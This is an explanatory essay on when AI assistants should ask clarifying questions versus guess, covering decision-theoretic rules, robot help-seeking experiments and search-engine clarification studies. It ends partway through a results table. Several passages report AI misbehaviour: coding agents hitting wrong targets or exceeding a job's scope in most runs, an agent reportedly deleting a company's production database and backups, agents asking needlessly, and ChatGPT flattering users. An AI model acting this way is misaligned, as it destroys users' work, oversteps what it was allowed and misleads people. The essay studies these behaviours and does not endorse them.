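# How Users React to AI Assistants That Ask Clarifying Questions, and Whether Commercial Pressure Discourages Asking

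## When an assistant should ask and when it should guess

People leave things out when they make requests in ordinary language to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "book a flight to London" without mentioning their budget, preferred departure time or limit on layovers. This request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the assistant needs to choose between different correct results. The assistant here is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or buying things. It can guess, by buying the cheapest fare and reporting the job done, or it can ask whether price or departure time matters more and wait for an answer.

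When an assistant guesses, it may or may not tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that do research for a user, sorts their responses to underspecified requests into those that ask, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of having noticed the gap. A wrong assumption is easier to correct when it is stated, because the user can see it.

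Guessing and asking both have drawbacks for the user. A company that sells an assistant has reasons to make it ask fewer questions, and the assistant may end up asking too few.

### Three kinds of question

A clarifying question is a question whose answer could change what the assistant should do, such as "Does price or departure time matter more?" A permission request is different because the assistant already has a next step and asks whether it may take it, as in "Shall I pay for this ticket with your saved card?" A follow-up offer, such as "Would you like a list of restaurants near your hotel?", comes after the assistant has answered and proposes more work or talk without resolving any uncertainty.

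Complaints about "too many questions" often confuse clarifying questions with offers to continue the conversation. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes an exchange in which ChatGPT gave a complete answer about heart valve replacement, then offered to discuss survival rates and famous people who have had the operation. The columnist spent half an hour on the celebrities and concluded that the offers exist to prolong the conversation. The original answer did not depend on a reply to any of them. OpenAI treated such offers as a matter of tone. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for March 16, 2026 announces an update to ChatGPT that reduces "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…". The entry does not indicate that OpenAI was cutting back on clarifying questions. If the columnist is right about the motive, which the column does not establish,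 commercial pressure produces more of these offers.

Users have a different complaint about permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for approval of every file write and shell command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced that default with an automated check on most of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, so many were probably clicking without reading. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan asks for permission too, but it also shows how the agent has interpreted what the user wants, and users evidently find much to correct. The 97% figure covers only permission requests, so it doesn't show whether users resent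 being asked what they meant.

Counts of how often an agent stops also combine different kinds of stops. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to seek approval before an action in 11%. A request for a password, for example, fits none of the three definitions. On a strict reading, 13% of the stops were clarifying questions. The share rises to 48% if it includes choices between approaches, where the user's answer also settles what the agent should do.

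Some pauses are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge as above the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, and it might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. By the definitions above, this is a permission request, since the agent already has a next step in mind. Asking whether the user would rather pay the excess or apply for an exception would be a clarifying question, and no document on the drive could answer it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between gaps that an agent can close by research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Looking things up is therefore an alternative to both guessing and asking, and the agent has to choose between those two only for whatever remains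 uncertain afterwards.

### The rule

An assistant should ask when

*probability of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > question cost*

Clarifying questions take users' time and attention, delay the result, and can annoy them. An assistant is over-asking when these drawbacks outweigh the expected benefit of the answer.

For example, suppose an agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess would take the user 10 minutes to fix. The expected loss is 2 minutes. The agent should ask if the user is at the keyboard and asking would take 1 minute, but it should guess if the user has gone to lunch and waiting would delay the work by 15 minutes. If a wrong guess would instead destroy 600 minutes of work, the expected loss is 120 minutes, and the agent should ask even if work stops until the user returns.

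The agent is equally unsure in all of these cases. A fixed instruction such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would make it ask in every case, even the one where it should guess. Dong and colleagues object to confidence thresholds because designers have to retune them for each task and for how much a question burdens the user.

Their own version of the rule is the general one from decision theory. Let *b* stand for the assistant's beliefs about what the user wants, and *V(b)* for the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. Each possible answer *y* to a question *q* would change the beliefs to *b_y*. The value of the information in the answer is

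*VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)*

where the sum runs over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The assistant asks if some question has a value greater than its cost. The simple rule is the special case in which the answer always removes the risk of error, so that the value of asking equals the whole expected loss from guessing. The general form also brings out a condition that is easy to miss: a question is worth nothing unless at least one possible answer would change the action. "Window or aisle?" is a useless question when only middle seats remain, however unsure the agent is about the user's taste.

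The loss from a wrong guess depends partly on how easily the user can correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compare the value of asking first with the value of acting and then hearing the user's correction. They tested the method on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the assistant asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total. A chatbot can reasonably guess much of the time if the user can fix a wrong answer with one more message, but an agent has more reason to ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

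### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

This reasoning is much older than today's language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz applied it to software that shares the initiative with its user. His example was LookOut, a system that ran on top of the Outlook mail program. LookOut analyzed each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether they wanted help, or filled in a draft appointment.

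Horvitz assigned a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

*p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)*

and the expressions for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against *p*, each is a straight line, and the best response at any point is the one whose line is highest. Doing nothing is best when *p* is low and acting is best when it is high. Asking usually wins somewhere in the middle, because an unneeded question does less harm than an unwanted action, while a question before a wanted action is a little worse than the action alone. The lines cross at two thresholds, one between inaction and dialog and one between dialog and action.

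Horvitz's graph has no numbers, so the scores in this example are invented. Acting scores 1 if the user wants help and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing scores 1 if the user doesn't want help and 0.2 if they do. Asking scores 0.8 in either case. LookOut should then do nothing when *p*, the probability that the user wants help, is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. If the user is busy and a question is more of a nuisance, the score for asking might fall to 0.6, and LookOut should then ask only when *p* is between 50% and 60%. If the score for asking is below about 0.56, LookOut should never ask.

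An AI company that finds its users are bothered by questions, and so builds an assistant that asks fewer, is applying the rule correctly so far. It misapplies the rule if it overstates the burden of questions or leaves out the losses from wrong guesses.

The other utilities also depend on circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for action. A large screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of it. Being in a hurry also lowers the threshold, because the user loses more if help doesn't arrive. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user, which avoided both a risky guess and a question.

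### What the rule needs and often lacks

LookOut had to estimate only one narrow thing, whereas an agent handling a free-form request has to estimate much more and often does so poorly.

The rule calls for a calibrated probability, meaning that guesses an agent rates as 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked agents built on the same models to review the results and estimate the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its attempts succeeded. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded 35% of the time, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 27% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was also overconfident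 on all five of the paper's benchmarks.

If a mistake would waste 10 minutes and a question would take 5, an agent with the Gemini figures would guess under this rule when it should ask. It would estimate its chance of being wrong at 23% and the expected loss at 2.3 minutes, when the true figures are 78% and 7.8 minutes. These figures apply only loosely to clarifying questions, because the agents were judging whether a piece of code worked, and many failures of that kind come from difficulty that no answer from a user would remove. All of these models also have successors by now. Still, an agent that misjudges its finished work so badly is unlikely to recognize accurately when it has misread a request.

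Agents also err toward asking too much. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing information, let them question a simulated user, and had a language model grade the questions. The grader judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and that Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

Agents seem to give little weight to the loss, the second quantity in the rule. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,208 versions of instructions for 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or would spread through a shared production system and be impossible to undo. Under the rule, the agents should have been much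 more reluctant to act when a mistake would spread and be irreversible, but they were barely more reluctant. According to the paper's introduction, the agents hit a wrong target or exceeded the scope of the job in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted; the abstract gives the same range for all runs. The experimenters had switched off confirmation of individual actions, so the agents' own judgment was the only check. Ji and colleagues also cite a real case from 2026 in which an agent reportedly at work on a test environment deleted the production database and backups of a company, PocketOS, and disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

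Sometimes the user does not notice that an assistant guessed wrong, because the result can look finished. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared complete task descriptions with versions that left out a constraint or made it ambiguous. Agents completed only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks with the altered versions, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Guessing is reasonable in many chats because mistakes are easy to correct, but someone has to notice them first.

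The rule also requires a user who can answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments from the 2000s in which the effect of an interruption depended on its timing, so the same question can be more disruptive at one moment than at another. Users also give wrong answers, and *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to a user's preferences, includes a proof that accounts for this. It shows that an agent should ask when its probability of error exceeds the error rate of the user's answers plus the burden of the question, with that burden measured as a fraction of the loss from a mistake. In the first example above, a user who answers wrongly 5% of the time reduces the saving from 2 minutes to 1.5, which still justifies a 1-minute question. At 12%, an error rate that a user who does not understand the options could easily reach, the saving falls to 0.8 minutes and the agent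 should guess.

### The claim in four links

The suspicion about commercial pressure can now take a precise form. It is that assistants guess in cases where the rule would have them ask, and that users' impatience is the cause. The causal story has four links:

1. Users dislike questions.
2. Measurements, such as ratings and usage figures, record the dislike.
3. Training and product decisions follow the measurements.
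4. Deference declines.

Deference means leaving a decision to a person when the agent is unsure what that person wants or would approve. Some theorists have designed agents around this idea. Deference is different from low autonomy, because autonomy is how much an agent does without a person's input or approval. An agent that works alone for three hours and stops only at the one point where it can't tell what its user wants is highly autonomous and still defers when it should.

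The first link depends heavily on the kind of question. Users might be sick of permission prompts and follow-up offers but still welcome a well-judged clarifying question. The second link has a timing problem because a rating given right after a question can reflect the user's annoyance but not the rework that the answer will prevent. Measures of output can also miss the value of asking. In *AM-Bench*, for example, the runs that failed to complete a task include some in which the agent had paused to request information it needed.

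A well-documented case is closely related to the third link. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had focused too much on short-term feedback. User reactions can therefore influence a model's behavior through training, and can distort it. But this case involved flattery and is not evidence about clarifying questions. The new default in Claude Code was a product decision that followed a measurement, but the measurement concerned permission requests.

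The fourth link is the easiest to misjudge from outside, because an assistant can ask fewer questions without deferring less. It may have stopped offering follow-ups, or learned to find information in the user's files instead of asking for it. Deference can also fall for reasons that have little to do with users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification once they raised its reasoning effort above the low setting. They suspect that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the question. Because researchers changed the setting and the users were simulated, the drop was not a direct response to real users' impatience. Past users' impatience could still have shaped the model's habits during training, but the experiment did not test for that.

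## What studies of robots that ask for help found, and how much carries over

Roboticists were testing how people react to a machine's questions long before chatbots were common, because mobile robots get lost, get stuck and often have no hands, so they need help. Their experiments bear on the first part of the claim, that users dislike being asked, and they used real people. In *LHAW* and the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model, which can't get annoyed, played the user.

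Most of the robots' requests were not for clarification, though. A robot that asks someone to press a lift button has already identified the next step but can't carry it out, so its request resembles a coding agent's request for a password. A robot that asks where it is comes closer to asking for clarification, since the answer can change its route, but the answer describes its location rather than what the user wants.

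### CoBot and the people it asked

CoBot is a wheeled robot without arms, built at Carnegie Mellon University. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, had it escort visitors to meetings. They describe an exchange in which the robot guides the visitor and the visitor helps with what it can't do, including telling it where it is when it loses track of its location.

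CoBot estimated its position from WiFi signals, keeping a large set of guesses about where it might be. It could be unsure because the guesses were too spread out, with a standard deviation above 2 metres, or because they implied different next moves, some a turn and others going straight on. The researchers compared several rules for asking on an 818-metre route with 12 meetings. With no help, CoBot took 1,692 seconds. When either kind of doubt was enough to trigger a question, it asked 62 times and took 2,015 seconds, about a quarter of which it spent waiting for answers. Only the strictest rule, which required both kinds of doubt, saved time. Under that rule, CoBot asked 8 times and took 1,653 seconds, 39 fewer than with no help.

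Five people who had never been in the building then followed CoBot to four meetings each. They rated the number of questions on a scale from −2 (too many) to 2 (too few). Three gave −1, one gave −2 and one gave 0. Four said they would use the robot again. The fifth, who had given −2, said he would if it asked less. He had rated all three of its other services as useful, while another visitor who saw little use in two of them still said they would use the robot again.

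Four of the five people thought CoBot asked too much, but three of those four would have kept it. A company that looked only at complaints about the questions would conclude that it should cut them, but it might leave them alone if it looked only at whether people would keep the robot. Five people are too few to establish a rate, though, and they couldn't compare CoBot with a version that didn't ask for help.

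Later CoBots carried messages and objects between floors and needed someone to press the lift buttons. If nobody was at the lift, a robot could wait or go and fetch someone from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about when they would be willing to help. Their answers depended on whether they were in a meeting, how many times the robot had asked them that week, and how recently it had last asked. The respondents were only imagining these requests, and people may be less patient when a robot actually interrupts them at work.

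When the researchers deployed the real CoBot robot, it completed 66 tasks that involved the lift and waited only about a minute for help each time, although their count of lift traffic had suggested that someone would come by every 5 to 10 minutes. People were following the robot because they found it interesting. In a later phase, after the novelty had worn off, CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before it gave up and went to look for help in the offices, so an hour-long experiment will tend to measure people when they are most patient.

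### A robot that asks in order to learn

The best evidence that people can like questions comes from a teaching task. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot, Simon, to recognize simple figures made from two colored paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of any square. The teacher laid out two shapes and told Simon whether they made a house. Simon could then ask for a particular change, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle, and the teacher could comply or ignore the request.

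Each participant taught four versions of the robot. One never asked questions. Another asked after every example. A third asked only when it had learned nothing from the teacher's last example, or when it would learn nothing from over 80% of the possible examples. The fourth asked only when the teacher invited a question.

People preferred every version of the robot that asked questions to the one that didn't. They found those versions more intelligent and easier to teach, and they enjoyed the sessions more, although some felt bombarded by the robot that asked every time. The robot also learned better when it asked. Only 6 of the 24 participants taught the silent robot its figure exactly, and they tended to overestimate how much it had learned. Given a choice between a robot that decided for itself when to ask and one that asked only when invited, two thirds chose the one that waited to be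 invited.

The study's design somewhat favored the versions that asked questions. Everyone taught the silent robot first, so they had more practice by the time Simon began to ask. Each version also came with its own figure, and some people found certain figures easier than others. More importantly, a teacher expects a pupil to ask questions, while someone who hands a job to an assistant usually wants to stop thinking about it, and a question makes them think about it again.

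### Trust, and willingness to help

A company might worry that asking questions makes its product look incompetent. In *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), 19 pairs of people built Lego models while a robot carried bricks and instructions between their desks. In the middle phase, an experimenter hidden in the next room made every second trip go wrong. The robot then said it was lost, stuck or in the wrong place, and asked for a push.

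The pairs resolved all 112 breakdowns, although one pair did nothing until the experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from about 3.7 to 3.4 out of 5 and recovered once it worked properly, but the dip was not statistically significant in so small a sample. It may reflect the breakdowns more than the requests, since the two always occurred together. Participants soon found the frequent requests annoying, especially when the robot needed rescuing on its last trip. Of the 38 participants, 24 could not imagine having the robot at home, mostly because it did nothing useful there, and only two mentioned the malfunctions.

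How a robot words its request can affect how much people like it without affecting their trust. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) showed 364 people a 90-second video in which a robot guide asks a visitor to press lift buttons. In some versions, the robot also explained why it needed help, for example that it could not quite reach. People who saw those versions liked the robot more (3.77 against 3.24) and were slightly more willing to use it (4.57 against 4.26 on a 7-point scale), but their ratings of trust did not differ. Telling the visitor what the button was for, as in "to call the lift", did not increase willingness. The robot asked for help in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether asking itself affected trust.

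These participants had little else to do, but Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, gave 140 people recruited online a job of their own. Each controlled an IT administrator who walked around a cartoon office fixing computers and lost points for being late. A mail robot sometimes stopped the administrator and asked for an escort to a room it could not find. People gave accurate help on only 29.3% of 1,260 requests, declined 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. Helping took time they needed for their own work, whereas in the Lego experiment it was the only way to finish the task.

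### Six differences between a lost robot and a language-model agent

None of these experiments compared a robot with a language-model agent that asked for the same thing. The mail robot, which existed only on a screen, comes closest. It got far less help than the physical robots did, but its helpers were also busier, so its lack of a body may not explain the gap. The conclusions below about language models are therefore mostly inference, taken one difference at a time.

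Users of a coding agent should be more tolerant of questions than bystanders asked to help a robot, because answering gets them better code, while the bystanders gain nothing. The Lego experiment offers some support for this, since the person who had given the robot its last command helped in 90% of the breakdowns and the person standing closest helped in 79%. One of the people who met the mail robot thought it should have asked the employees responsible for it. But having a stake in the result doesn't guarantee patience. CoBot was serving its visitors, and most of them still wanted fewer questions. Language-model experiments can't easily isolate the effect of having a stake, because a chatbot can normally ask only the person who gave it the task.

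People can see that a robot without arms can't press a button, but they can't see a language model's uncertainty. Users who think they have been clear may take a question as a sign that the assistant wasn't paying attention, which should make them less tolerant of it. People judged the mail robot in a similar way, and one commented that "it seemed like it should be smart enough to know the layout". An assistant can make up for some of this by showing the user the problem, for example by saying "There are two customers named Martin Lee. Which one should get the refund?" In the lift videos, a stated reason reduced viewers' confusion about the request from 3.5 to 1.9 on a 7-point scale, even though they could already see that the robot had no arms. It would be simple to run the same test on a chatbot by having it ask a question with and without the reason. Anthropic's classification of Claude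 Code's stops separates requests for missing credentials, where the need is obvious, from requests for clarification, but a count of stops doesn't measure how users felt about them.

Physical effort puts some people off helping a robot. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), 24 participants each received nine requests from a robot in street scenarios, and the only refusals came from two people who did not want to push it when it was stuck. Typing an answer is less work than pushing a robot, which should make people more tolerant of a chatbot's questions. But pressing a lift button for a robot takes no thought, while a user asked by a coding agent to choose between two database designs may have to spend ten minutes understanding the options, and may then choose badly. Even easy questions can be unwelcome if there are too many. Answering CoBot's question about its location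 took only a click on a map, and its visitors still thought it asked too often. Studies of chatbots could compare easy questions with hard ones, but not physical help with information, because a language model on its own can't ask for a push.

A question takes time to answer and also delays the work. For CoBot, the two times were about the same, because the visitor stood beside it and answered in about 8 seconds. A user who has left a software agent to work alone may need the same 8 seconds to answer, but the work stops until they come back. Users will probably be less tolerant of questions that cause this delay, but more tolerant when the job is long, since one question takes little time compared with an afternoon's work. The robot studies can't show which effect is larger, because their tasks lasted minutes and the helper was always nearby. Usage data from coding agents are better suited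 to comparing them.

CoBot's visitors could not choose a different robot, and most participants in the other experiments had agreed to stay until the end. A chatbot user can open a competitor's product in seconds. This doesn't make a question more annoying, but it means an annoyed user can easily leave, which a company will notice. A commercial assistant should therefore be able to ask fewer questions before it loses users, unless competitors' wrong guesses drive them back. The argument about commercial pressure depends heavily on this difference, and it is where the robot studies provide the least evidence. At most, they asked people whether they would use the robot again. A proper test would let people switch freely between assistants that ask at different rates, and would follow them long enough for them to discover the wrong guesses.

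The last difference is the number of machines each person supervises. In the Lego experiment two people looked after one robot, while a programmer may have several agents running at once. If each of six agents asks one question every half hour, the programmer gets a question every five minutes on average. Tolerance for each agent's questions should therefore fall as the number of agents rises. The CoBot survey offers some support for this, since people's willingness to help depended on how often and how recently they had been asked, but it concerned requests from a single robot. An experiment with language models would have to vary the number of agents while keeping each one's rate of asking the same.

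### Which findings should transfer

The high rates of help in the laboratory probably don't carry over to AI assistants. People helped CoBot quickly while it was a novelty, and chatbots haven't been a novelty for years. Some people also helped because they saw the robot as a fellow creature in difficulty. One person felt sorry for the mail robot because "We've all been the new girl once". In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, people were more willing to help when the robot asked playfully than when it presented the request as work. A programmer in the middle of a task might find the same playfulness irritating. Cameron and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a robot that admitted its limits because they liked it more, so that result may depend partly on the robot's charm.

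Findings about attention are more likely to carry over, because a person's attention is limited whatever is asking for it. One such finding is that people differ greatly in how burdensome they find questions. CoBot asked its five visitors nearly the same number of questions, but their ratings ranged from "about right" to the bottom of the scale. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that the robot should account for the burden of questions separately for each user. Nanavati and colleagues saw similar variation, with some people helping only in their free time and others helping even when it might make them late. An assistant that asks everyone at the same rate will annoy some users and guess too often for others.

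The relevance of a question should matter at least as much for software as for robots. When CoBot's rule was to ask whenever its position was too uncertain, 16 of its 25 questions came in hallways, where it usually only had to keep going. It asked none there under a rule that also required uncertainty about its next move. People seem to notice when a robot asks for something it doesn't need. Some of Simon's teachers tested it on the example it had requested and found that it already knew the answer. When Simon decided when to ask, most of the requests that teachers ignored would have taught it nothing. Cakmak and colleagues suspect that such requests also made people less willing to answer the useful ones.

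People also dislike being asked for help that the robot could have found elsewhere. In Rosenthal and Veloso's survey, 80% said they would be more likely to leave their office and help if the robot had already checked for someone at the lift. After a trip to the lift that was unnecessary because someone else was there, 47% were willing to help again within 8 hours, compared with 69% when nobody else had been available. The equivalent for a coding agent is to search the project's files before asking the user something written in them.

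The evidence on timing is the most precise. Nanavati and colleagues fitted this model to their data:

*P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h + c₁ + c₂·b + c₃·b·ρ*

Here *h* is how helpful a given person is, *b* is how busy they are, from 0 (free time) to 1 (no time to spare), and *ρ* is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The constants *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* are estimated from the data. Because *ρ* appears only multiplied by *b*, it has no effect when *b* is zero. Repeated requests reduced help from people in a hurry but did not measurably reduce it from people with free time. In a second study, a robot that used this model to plan its requests asked less often than robots with simpler models and still received more help on average.

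If the same holds for software, users who complain about too many questions may often be objecting to the timing, and an assistant could annoy them less by saving a question for a better moment instead of dropping it. Recognizing that moment is difficult. The mail robot's planner had a number for how busy each person was, because the experimenters had set the deadlines themselves. A chatbot usually has only the text of the conversation, and someone who sends a short message may be in a hurry or may just write short messages.

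## How people respond when a search engine or chatbot asks first

Unlike most of the robots, which needed a push or a button pressed, search engines and chatbots ask what the user wants. These are clarifying questions in the strict sense, and the person who answers them also gets the better result. How much of a burden they are depends on the design. A search engine can put its question above the results and let people ignore it, while a chatbot that asks first makes them wait.

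### Questions that people can ignore

Microsoft's Bing search engine was asking clarifying questions two years before ChatGPT appeared. For some searches, it showed a question above the results with up to five clickable answers, and clicking one ran a new search. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, examined 74.6 million displays of these questions. They reported how many clicks each kind of question got relative to the average, but not the average itself. Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2024), in *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification*, describe engagement with such questions as low.

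Click rates differed by as much as 500% between question templates. Bing often asked "What would you like to know about…?", which suits almost any search, but people clicked on it relatively rarely. They clicked much more often on "Who are you shopping for?" The number of answers offered made little difference.

When people don't click on a clarifying question, it doesn't necessarily mean the question was unwelcome. People clicked less than half as often when a search term could refer to several different things as when it had one meaning with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top results often covered the most likely meaning, so people went straight to them. People also clicked more after typing longer searches, yet *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* found that short, ambiguous searches benefit a great deal from clarification. A company that judged questions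 only by clicks might remove some useful ones.

Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used Bing's clarifying questions than in Bing searches overall. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from behavior, such as leaving a result quickly or rewording the search. They caution that the comparison is not fully representative, because Bing showed no question for many searches. People also chose whether to click, so those who did may have been the ones with the most to gain.

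Zamani and colleagues then used the clicks to train a model that selects which question to show. On their test data, the questions it chose got 92% more engagement than those chosen by an earlier method. User reactions shaped what the system asked, as in the argument about commercial pressure, but they pushed it toward better questions. The model always had to show a question, so the experiment could not have detected any pressure to stop asking.

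Controlled studies confirm that the quality of the questions matters. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions helped people search and left them more satisfied, while mediocre and poor ones did harm. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 paid participants use an imitation of Bing, and varied the order of good and bad questions. One task was to plan a visit to Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and a poor one asked what participants wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

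People clicked on 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones. Average satisfaction was 3.33 out of 5 with no questions, 3.00 with only poor ones and 3.65 with only good ones. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and the paper does not report whether they are statistically significant.

After a poor clarifying question, people still engaged with a later good one in 61% of cases, compared with 12% when the later question was also poor. But average satisfaction was lower in sessions where a good question followed a poor one (3.04) than in those where it followed another good one (3.33).

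The same study shows that asking too often can slow people down. They found about 1.7 relevant pages a minute when the system showed no questions and 2.0 when it showed only good ones. When it showed a question on every search, whatever the quality, they found at most 1.4.

### How many questions shoppers will answer

For *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) built a shopping system that narrowed down a product catalogue by asking questions. Participants read a product description, which then disappeared, and tried to find the product by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about its features. After each answer they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time.

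For one group, the system secretly replaced participants' answers with the correct ones. For the other, it used their real answers, which were wrong 12% of the time even though they had just read the description. On average, the first group answered 11 questions per product and the second answered 21.

The second group answered more questions because the wrong answers made the system take longer to find the product, not because they liked questions more. In the first group, 77% stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired of answering. In the second group, 38% had found it and 34% were tired. Only 40% of the second group said they would use such a system in future, compared with 61% of the first. A company could easily mistake the second group's extra answers for a sign that they liked the system more.

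### Chatbots that ask before they answer

Chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions, so ordinary use offers few chances to observe how people react to being asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested language models on ambiguous questions and found that they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of cases. Researchers who want to study people's reactions therefore have to make chatbots ask more often.

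For a University of Hawai‘i dissertation, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) built a system that asks three questions before writing a short document, such as a letter or a proposal. Despite the title, these are clarifying questions rather than follow-up offers, because the answers shape the document. The system wrote one version with the answers and one without them, then showed the two side by side without labels.

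In the main study, 65 people compared 71 pairs of documents. They preferred the version that used their answers in 41 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in 5. In 36 cases, people then asked the system to revise one or both documents. After the revisions, they preferred the version based on their answers in only 18 cases and the other in 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. Correcting a draft can partly replace answering questions beforehand, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found with simulated users.

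Sixty percent of participants disagreed that answering the questions was annoying, and the rest were neutral or agreed. While 85% were willing to answer questions if this led to better results, the question was worded so that the benefit was a given. People abandoned 14 of the 89 requests before finishing the survey. Because every participant had to answer questions, the study can't show whether fewer would have left without them.

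In an earlier pilot with eight people, participants saw no value in being asked "What is the name of your organization?", because they could fill in the name afterwards. They preferred questions that raised something they hadn't considered, and this changed Tix's view of what the questions were for. In the main study, 75% agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. The value-of-information rule leaves out this benefit, because it assumes that what the user wants is fixed and the assistant just doesn't know it.

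Google researchers found a similar preference for being asked questions among people seeking information about their own health. In the first of four studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot that answered immediately with one that asked questions for at least four turns first. Eight of the ten participants preferred the chatbot that asked first. One participant said this approach was closer to how a doctor would work.

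In the second study, however, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. This chatbot gave long answers and put its questions in different places, sometimes in the middle of an answer. Some participants didn't notice the questions or thought they didn't matter, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". From a usage log alone, a researcher couldn't tell these participants from people who disliked being asked.

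In the last study, 130 people tried two chatbots. One showed its clarifying questions in one column and its current best answer in another. The other was an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked a clarifying question in only 8% of its first replies. People found the first chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which they would use for a future topic. The chatbots also had different layouts, which may explain some of the difference.

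### Questions make people check the answer less

A clarifying question can improve an answer but leave the user worse at catching mistakes in it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled online experiment. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock, choosing an apartment or booking a group dinner.

Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the instructions left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the instructions didn't specify whether participants preferred to install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts.

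The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance. Each participant saw three, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find an error by comparing the recommendation with them. They then either used the recommendation unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
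|---|---:|---:|
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

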